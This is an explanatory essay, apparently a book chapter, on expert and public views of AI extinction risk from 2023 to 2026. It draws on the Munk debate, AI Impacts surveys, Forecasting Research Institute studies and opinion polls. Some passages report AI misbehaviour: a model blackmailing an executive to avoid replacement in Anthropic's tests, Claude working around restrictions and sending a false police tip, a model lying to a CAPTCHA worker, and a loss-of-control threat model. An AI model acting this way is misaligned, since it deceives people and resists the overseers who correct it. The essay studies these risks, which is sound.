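*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published in October by Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2023), was the fullest statement of the case that year. Its 24 authors included Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They observed that in 2019 GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, that companies could soon afford training runs a hundred or more times larger, and that there was no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. They thought governments should take seriously the possibility that general AI systems would outperform people in many critical fields within that decade or the next.

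Bengio, Hinton and colleagues were also more specific than the debaters about what loss of control might involve. A system pursuing an unwanted goal could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers as computer worms already do. Since AI was writing more and more software, it could also insert flaws into that software and later use them to enter the computers that run banks, supply chains and armies. Human criminals or spies have done each of these things, which makes each one easier to believe than the whole list. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued that nobody knew how to make sure a system wouldn't do these things, though they did not show that any would. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and rejected the idea that people had to choose between addressing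 present harms and future ones.

### Four replies from the sceptics

Mitchell's main answer was that such machines were a long way off. She told Griffiths that people learn how the world works by acting on it from infancy, and that much of what they learn is never put into words. Language models learn only from text, so she did not think they could have that kind of knowledge. She also said that they had no desires or agency, and that users saw a mind in them because people readily see one in anything that talks. LeCun agreed that language models lacked essential components such as planning, and he bet that such models would disappear within five years.

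Mitchell argued that AI systems would not surpass people, at least for the foreseeable future. Bengio agreed that important ingredients were missing and did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, but he worried about what would happen when somebody supplied those ingredients. Mitchell had no argument that nobody would ever supply them, and she said she could not possibly predict AI 500 years ahead, so her case was about timing. Tegmark replied that most AI researchers had been wrong about timing only three years earlier, when they expected the mastery of language to take decades.

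LeCun, by contrast, told a press event in Paris that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. But he denied that they would want to take over. He told Griffiths that humans seek dominance because they evolved in hierarchical groups, as baboons and chimpanzees did, whereas orangutans are also clever but have no desire to dominate anybody. Even among people, he argued, the most intelligent are not usually the ones who want to lead.

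The point about orangutans is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings ambition. But Bengio had argued that a system with no desire for power could still seek control because control was useful. LeCun could fairly have said that a system will not always take a useful step. A chess program would win more often if it bribed the referee, but it never tries because it considers only moves on the board. Bengio's argument applies to systems that pursue goals over long periods and understand their own situation, so the risk he described depends largely on whether people build such systems.

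LeCun expected people to build human-level AI safely. He called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and said that asking in 2023 how to make such AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He expected engineers to begin with systems much less intelligent than people, test them in a closed environment, and improve them gradually. The machines would run in a data centre with an off switch. If they turned out to be unsafe, nobody would build them, just as nobody had built nuclear-powered cars. He had a design in mind but admitted that it had not been built, so "we don't know if it works." His argument denies both that an AI's goals will stay wrong and that people will be unable to correct them.

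Mitchell reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Karl von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, summarised the four positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). On his account, Mitchell held that a superintelligent machine would be intelligent enough to understand what people really wanted. One of his readers answered that it could understand what people wanted and not care.

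The turbojet analogy is limited because engineers learned from failed engines, which could not hide their faults or resist repair. Trial and error works for AI as long as people can see what is going wrong and can still change it. LeCun assumed they would be able to, and he may be right. He also trusted everyone to stop when they saw danger. Tegmark thought commercial pressure had already "thrown all our wisdom out the window", since companies had connected their models to the internet and taught them to write code. Nuclear cars are a comforting example partly because hardly anyone needed one, but governments built thousands of nuclear weapons because their rivals were building them.

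LeCun responded to concerns about misuse by arguing that "the good people" were more numerous and better funded, and would have more powerful AI. Social networks, for example, already used AI to find terrorist propaganda. His argument works where defence is about as easy as attack, but it is less reassuring about a virus, because one person can release it while defenders have to vaccinate millions.

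Mitchell's remaining objection was that predictions of extinction were speculation without a mechanism. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes her warning in the debate against "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI". She had examined a well-known story in which GPT-4 was said to have hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps programs out of websites, and lied to him about why. In her reconstruction, a human tester had suggested hiring someone and typed everything in, and GPT-4 had no access to the web. She regarded deliberate misuse as the only plausible danger, but thought a society with many layers of institutions and technology could withstand it. She thought AI might spread disinformation, magnify bias or disrupt economies without coming close to killing everyone.

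Here she denied the last step of the argument, from serious harm to extinction, and I think few of her opponents' replies addressed this objection directly.

Hendrycks compared the signatories to nuclear scientists in the 1930s, who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb. But by 1939 those physicists had split uranium and could measure the neutrons that would sustain a chain reaction. Nobody in 2023 had a comparable measurement for AI. Bengio gave a better answer, that ignorance supports neither side. If the missing ingredients might arrive in a few years or in a few decades, he asked, "can we take a chance?" His argument is a reason to study the danger and prepare for it, but it is little evidence of how large the danger is.

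The two sceptics therefore disagreed with each other almost as much as with their opponents. Mitchell thought superhuman machines were too remote to plan for, while LeCun expected them and trusted people to keep them obedient. LeCun was closer to Bengio than the debate format suggested, since both thought safety would take hard work. LeCun denied the threat because he expected that work to be done, whereas Bengio saw the threat as the reason to do it.

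In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio asks how rational colleagues who share humanist values can disagree so strongly, and calls for more humility. He also denies telling the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work, a phrase other outlets had repeated.

### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Von Wendt reports that the voting system broke down at the end of the evening and that the organisers collected the second vote by email. The result shown at the end of the video was 61% to 39%, but the final count was 64% to 36%.

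Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the shift as three points and names the sceptics as winners. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives it as four. Rounding could account for the difference, because if two percentages are three points apart after rounding to whole numbers, the true gap can be anything from two points to almost four. A headline that the Munk Debates reproduced from The Hub says that a few people "were persuaded otherwise", and the summary below it says that only 3% changed their opinions. The votes don't show that, because the net shift would also be three points if ten people in a hundred moved to the sceptics and seven moved the other way.

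The sceptics won under the debate's rules, although almost two-thirds of those who voted still thought AI was an existential threat. Nobody has published how many people answered the email, so the shift in the vote may reflect who replied. Even a complete count would have measured only persuasion, because the audience had no way to check claims about machines that did not exist. The side that starts with two-thirds of the room also has more supporters to lose. Von Wendt suspected that Mitchell's dismissiveness had made LeCun look like the moderate on stage, though he called this highly speculative.

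### What later evidence has changed

The claim that language models could not plan or reason well enough to matter has held up worst. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Anthropic's Claude translated about 535,000 lines of a software project into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). LeCun's five-year bet runs until mid-2028, but the leading systems are still built on language models, which makes another of his 2023 remarks more important. He told Griffiths that such models were "intrinsically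 unsafe", but that he was not worried, because he expected more controllable systems to replace them and had a possible design of his own.

Evidence has also accumulated about models' goals and whether they accept correction, mostly from tests. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers to work in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, though nobody had told it to value its own survival. But the researchers had written the scenario to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The result therefore shows that models can behave as Bengio feared, but not how often they would.

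Real cases have since occurred on a small scale. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Mitchell had dismissed the CAPTCHA story because a person had typed in every step, which was not true of these cases.

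LeCun's expectation that engineers would fix faults as they found them has had some support. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) cut older Claude models' misbehaviour on one test to about zero by training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Engineers can evidently repair the faults they know about, but they may not be able to tell from a good score whether they have repaired the rest.

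The evaluation group METR weighed these considerations together in October 2026, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR relied mostly on something like Mitchell's argument in the Toronto debate, that the machines are not yet capable enough, and much less on LeCun's, that their makers have them under control. Mitchell's argument becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

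Institutions have coped with the failures so far, but those failures were minor, so this evidence is little help in judging whether a serious one would end in extinction.

### Where the scientists stand now

Bengio has become more alarmed. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing its own goals, and in October 2026 he urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, still fears that machines will take control, but in August 2025 he suggested addressing this by giving them something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. Both men signed a statement that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could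 be done safely.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, to build systems that learn how the physical world works. He still believes that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In a 2025 column for *Science*, *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, Mitchell argued that chatbots deceive their users because their training teaches them to play roles and please people. She saw no need to suppose that they had intentions like a person's. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are also sceptics, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that this will not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

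## Surveys of researchers, forecasters and executives

Kyunghyun Cho had complained that a few famous scientists were speaking for a field of thousands. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed researchers across the field. Katja Grace, who led the survey, had run smaller versions in 2016 and 2022. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version under the same title in October 2025.

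### What the researchers answered

AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It had working email addresses for 18,459 of them and offered each $50 to complete a survey that took about 16 minutes. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

Nearly all respondents got two questions that covered human extinction or something similar. For the first, they had to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist one day, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second question came near the end and was chosen at random from three more direct ones about the probability of "human extinction or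 similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which differed in the cause or the time period.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, supposing high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
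| The same, from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, the same as in the table's second row. A few very worried people raise the mean but hardly affect the median. The press preferred the median, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of January 2024 as variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the median can be 5% even when respondents agree very little, and in this survey one in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

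Among respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Respondents worried most about present harms and misuse. Asked about eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses.

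Respondents were also divided over the pause letter's demand. About 35% said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. They agreed more about safety research, with 70% wanting society to give it higher priority.

Researchers were no more pessimistic in 2023 than in 2022, despite the year's open letters. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and answers to the two direct questions AI Impacts asked in both years barely changed. Yet respondents now gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, thirteen years sooner than the 2022 estimate. Unlike researchers as a group, Hinton had become more frightened as his own estimate of the date moved closer.

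### Who replied

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted did not answer, and their opinions may have differed from those of the people who did. Dietterich, who had compared the year's open statements to fundraising letters, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face did not reply because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that respondents would be more junior than the field as a whole, or more eager to be heard. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences.

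A response rate of 15% is not unusual. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the predicted rate for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A normal response rate can still produce a biased sample, so the checks on who answered matter more.

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Mitchell was partly right, because researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. But seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was. Women were also under-represented and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the field. People in Asia replied less often too, which would have made the results look slightly less alarming, since respondents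 who had studied there gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

To avoid attracting people who were already worried about AI, AI Impacts described the subject in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, although the invitation linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing.

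The most useful check for selection bias uses the respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines more intelligent than people. AI Impacts found that their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so campaigners rushing to take part can't explain the headline figure. The check is weaker against the opposite bias, in which people who find the subject silly delete the invitation or, like Dietterich, read the questions and quit.

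The estimate depends heavily on these checks. If all 15,681 people who didn't reply would have answered below 10%, then the 38% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, about 1,050 people, make up only 5.7% of those contacted. Applying the 51% from the question about control to all respondents gives about 1,430 people, or 7.7%. If everyone who didn't reply would have answered 10% or more, the share is above 90%.

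The low figure is very unlikely to be right. It assumes that every worried researcher answered a vague email, and that none was too busy or shared Mitchell's habits. If people who didn't reply were half as likely as respondents to answer 10% or more, the share would be between 22% and 30%. Even at the low figure, more than a thousand published researchers saw at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction. That refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which was one of Grace's reasons for thinking the survey worthwhile. It does not establish what half of all AI researchers believe. The median is even less certain, because it would fall well below 5% if most of the people who didn't reply saw no danger at all.

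Other surveys also found either a low median estimate of risk or a minority who were worried. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance. In another survey, from 2022, 36% of language-technology researchers thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

Critics also objected that AI Impacts had received funds from Open Philanthropy and other backers of the effective altruism movement. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. She also pointed out that much of the survey's funding went to paying respondents, to persuade uninterested people to take part. The funding is a good reason to examine the wording of the questions, which AI Impacts published.

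### What the questions measured

Dietterich complained that many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some made respondents assume high-level machine intelligence would be built. The general question about long-run outcomes did include that assumption, but respondents gave higher probabilities on the three direct questions, which did not include it, so the assumption alone can't explain the results.

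The wording of the questions affected the answers. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Yet the median was 10% for the narrower event and 5% for the broader one, and respondents in 2022 showed the same pattern. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the groups should have been similar. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

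The answers about timing were even less consistent. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same odds on machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. Respondents whom AI Impacts asked for a date also expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while those it asked for the probability by a fixed year expected it in 34.

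Some critics suspect that people write "5%" when they mean a tiny chance. In a 2023 study by another team, members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after reading examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies in the AI Impacts document that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would probably have entered 0% or 1%. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Both replies are reasonable, but nobody has repeated the experiment on AI researchers.

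It is also unclear which outcome respondents had in mind. AI Impacts acknowledges that because it combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", it cannot tell how much probability respondents gave each, and that the share for literal extinction may be low. The term "p(doom)", informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is ambiguous in the same way. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use it to mean literal extinction and others include less complete disasters.

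Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism, and that such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. His complaint is fair if a government wants to know what to prevent, because a minister can't tell from a median of 5% whether to worry about viruses, hacking or disobedient machines. Only the question about control named a cause, and it didn't describe how people would lose control or what would follow. Grace defended the survey more narrowly, saying that it was important to know whether researchers thought existential risk was a concern, and that at least one survey should find out.

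### Whether anyone can forecast this

Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analysed the risks carefully, and AI Impacts had not asked them to justify their numbers. Grace and colleagues accept that experts in a subject often forecast badly. Grace defends the survey by arguing that any policy on AI is already a bet on the future, and that many informed guesses are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge.

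Respondents gave even odds that within 27 years, or by about 2050, AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. The proof did not quite meet the survey's condition because Alpöge had guided the approach, but it suggests that the respondents were much too cautious about mathematics.

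From June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. The 169 participants forecast dangers including AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and tried to persuade one another. The institute published the results in July 2023. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%.

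By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check the forecasts for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate overall, and that individuals in both groups had done no better than simply predicting that nothing would change.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Language models scored higher than expected on three standard tests, and in July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching that level by then, and experts had given it 8.6%. On average, superforecasters had given the four outcomes a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%.

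The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the short-term results don't show that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. Someone can be wrong about how soon a model will solve hard mathematics problems and still be right that such a model won't kill anyone. The short-term results weaken the case for trusting superforecasters over experts on AI, but they give little reason to trust either group's forecasts for 2100.

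### What sceptics and worried experts could not settle

The institute then tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts for eight weeks of reading and discussion in April and May 2023. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) summarises the study. Open Philanthropy funded the study, and its staff and other effective altruists had suggested the worried participants. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them does not show how much the wider field disagrees.

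The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median worried participant spent 31. During the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

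Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. There is a limit to what one crux can do. If X is the catastrophe and C is the event that the crux is about, a consistent person's estimates must satisfy

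P(X) = P(C) × P(X if C happens) + P(not C) × P(X if C doesn't happen).

Jhrosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who starts at 25% and thinks C has a 20% chance of happening. The participant's estimate drops to 6.2% if C happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't, so the weighted average is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). In a second example, a sceptic who starts at 1% moves to 3.37% if C happens and 0.41% if it doesn't. C would change either person's estimate considerably if it happened, but there is an 80% chance that it would not, and then neither estimate would move far.

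One of the best cruxes the study found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted real-world demonstrations. The blackmail that Anthropic provoked in its tests comes closer to such a demonstration, although the scenario was set in a fictional company. The worried group would have learned more from progress in alignment research, so evidence that persuaded one side would often not persuade the other.

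The sceptics did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the worried group expected it in 2045. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fate of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. Both starting points are defensible, but they imply very different odds even before considering any facts about AI.

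The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median worried participant a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Several sceptics disliked the label, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance. Two people whose estimates for this century differ by a factor of more than a hundred can therefore still want similar precautions.

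### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned, which suggests that information might narrow the gap. Field received 111 responses to 1,090 emails. He asked people how well they knew technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Hinton's warning about control as a subgoal. In his table, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 33% were unfamiliar even with "the AI alignment problem".

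Field describes two clusters of belief. People in one regard AI as a tool, think that catastrophic risks are overstated and believe that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People in the other expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Academics were close to neutral on the claim that we can always turn AIs off, averaging 2.93 on a scale where 5 means strong agreement, while safety researchers averaged 1.29. But the clusters do not divide neatly into worried and carefree people, since 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought those risks were overstated.

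Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to. Part of the correlation may come from the difference between this small, already worried group and everyone else.

The larger studies suggest that familiarity with the subject has a modest effect on people's estimates. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher probabilities, but those who had thought little about it still had a median of 5%. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project learned the arguments thoroughly, and their estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Field hopes that teaching researchers the basic concepts will improve communication about AI safety. It may, but it probably wouldn't make their estimates converge.

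### The chief executives

In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute polled 119 chief executives at an invitation-only online meeting. According to Fortune (2023), 34% said AI could destroy humanity within ten years and another 8% said within five, for a total of 42%, or about 50 people. Futurism described the other 58% as "not worried". Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, the Yale professor who ran the meeting, told Egan of CNN that the findings were "pretty dark and alarming".

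The executives' answers are less alarming than they look. Someone who thinks that AI has the potential to destroy humanity may still put the chance at one in a thousand, so the 42% who held this view cannot be compared with a probability from AI Impacts. The poll covered executives who had accepted an invitation to one event, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, who had no special knowledge of AI. It does show that by June the fear had spread well beyond researchers and AI companies, to people who were deciding whether to buy the technology.

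### Expert opinion in 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote its *FAQ*, so there is no direct successor to the 2023 figures. The best recent evidence comes from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned repeatedly since mid-2025. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

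| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures aren't comparable with those of 2023, because a disaster can kill a tenth of humanity without causing extinction, and people could lose control of their future without mass deaths. But they show how strongly experts connect the danger to the speed of AI progress.

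Progress was already faster than some of the panel's forecasts implied. In a survey that began on 20 April, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Both surveys also closed months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

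Estimates for smaller disasters are much higher. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. In 2022, superforecasters had been far less worried than AI experts about extinction, but they were slightly more worried about these smaller disasters. Even so, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive.

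*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a separate study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Initiative, reports a seemingly more alarming result. A panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. However, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives a broad definition of catastrophe, which covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a wave of fraud could qualify even if nobody died.

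In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute panel agreed that rapid progress raises the danger because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity, a difference that can't be seen in their numerical forecasts.

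## What opinion polls found

In early April 2023, soon after the press reported the pause letter, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI might wipe out humanity. Nineteen percent said they were very concerned, and 27% said they were somewhat concerned.

People complained on social media and in the press that the two earlier questions had frightened respondents. One was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and the other quoted the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" from the pause letter. YouGov therefore polled another 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, listed AI among nine possible causes, let people answer that AI could not end humanity, and asked about the pause afterwards. The level of concern about AI hardly changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, while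 10% said it was impossible for AI to end humanity.

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 4,415 adults online on 9–15 May. According to Inquirer's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), 61% believed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. The Center for AI Safety cited this poll in the press release for its extinction statement. As with Yale's poll of chief executives, agreement with such a mild claim does not show how likely people thought a disaster was.

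Rethink Priorities, a think tank, ran two polls. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) describes the first, which 2,444 adults completed on 14 April. It estimates that 51% of Americans supported a pause and 25% opposed it. It also estimates that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty years. On 2–3 June, Rethink Priorities showed the new extinction statement to 2,407 adults and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

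YouGov and Rethink Priorities both relied on people who had volunteered to take online surveys. Rethink Priorities corrected for this by working out how answers varied with age, education, party and other traits, and predicting how a population with the national mix of those traits would have answered. This method can correct for a sample with too many graduates, but not for a difference that nobody measured, such as whatever makes a person sign up for surveys. Elsey and Moss tested the suspicion that people who spend a lot of time online worry more about AI, and found that infrequent internet users were, if anything, more concerned.

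### Why the answers seem to conflict

People who told pollsters that AI might end humanity did not treat it as a pressing problem. In YouGov's second poll, 66% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons causing extinction, and 66% about world war. Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI. A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion, which shows how easily people express concern when a pollster names a danger.

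Elsey and Moss asked respondents which cause of human extinction was most likely. Of those polled, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, the lowest share for any of the five specific causes listed. This is compatible with 46% being concerned about AI, because people can worry about AI and still think another cause is more likely.

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Elsey and Moss point out that it can mean the respondent thinks a disaster is likely, thinks it would be terrible, or often worries about it. They asked separately about worry in daily life and estimated that 72% of adults worried about the negative effects of AI only a little or not at all. In the June poll, taken days after the extinction statement, the figure was 68%.

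*US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (AI Impacts, 2023), a review of about 28 surveys, found that less than 1% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue when they had to name one themselves. When pollsters asked specifically about AI's dangers, people were more concerned about misinformation, automation and the loss of privacy than about losing control of AI.

Some respondents gave inconsistent answers. Before YouGov mentioned any cause, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. Minutes later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, though that is only one possible cause. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey were inconsistent in the same way.

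Percentages are just as unreliable. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26% and the median 15%, but the most common was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of the public would have answered exactly zero. AI Impacts mentions another survey with a median of 1%, and argues that people's true estimate must be far below 15% because they consider several other dangers larger. The arithmetic supports this. Someone who gives AI a 15% chance and each of four other causes a higher chance must put the total risk of extinction above 75%, if only one of them can cause it. But only 51% of YouGov's respondents thought extinction even somewhat likely within the next thousand years.

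The polls gave mixed results by age. In YouGov's poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But 18-to-24-year-olds were the age group most likely to disagree with the extinction statement, and in April the oldest respondents had been the most supportive of a pause. Many people were probably forming an opinion as they answered, and Elsey and Moss warn of "pseudo-opinions" on a subject that was new to most respondents.

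### How far the wording moved the result

The pause allows a cleaner test, because YouGov assigned the people in its second poll at random to one of three wordings.

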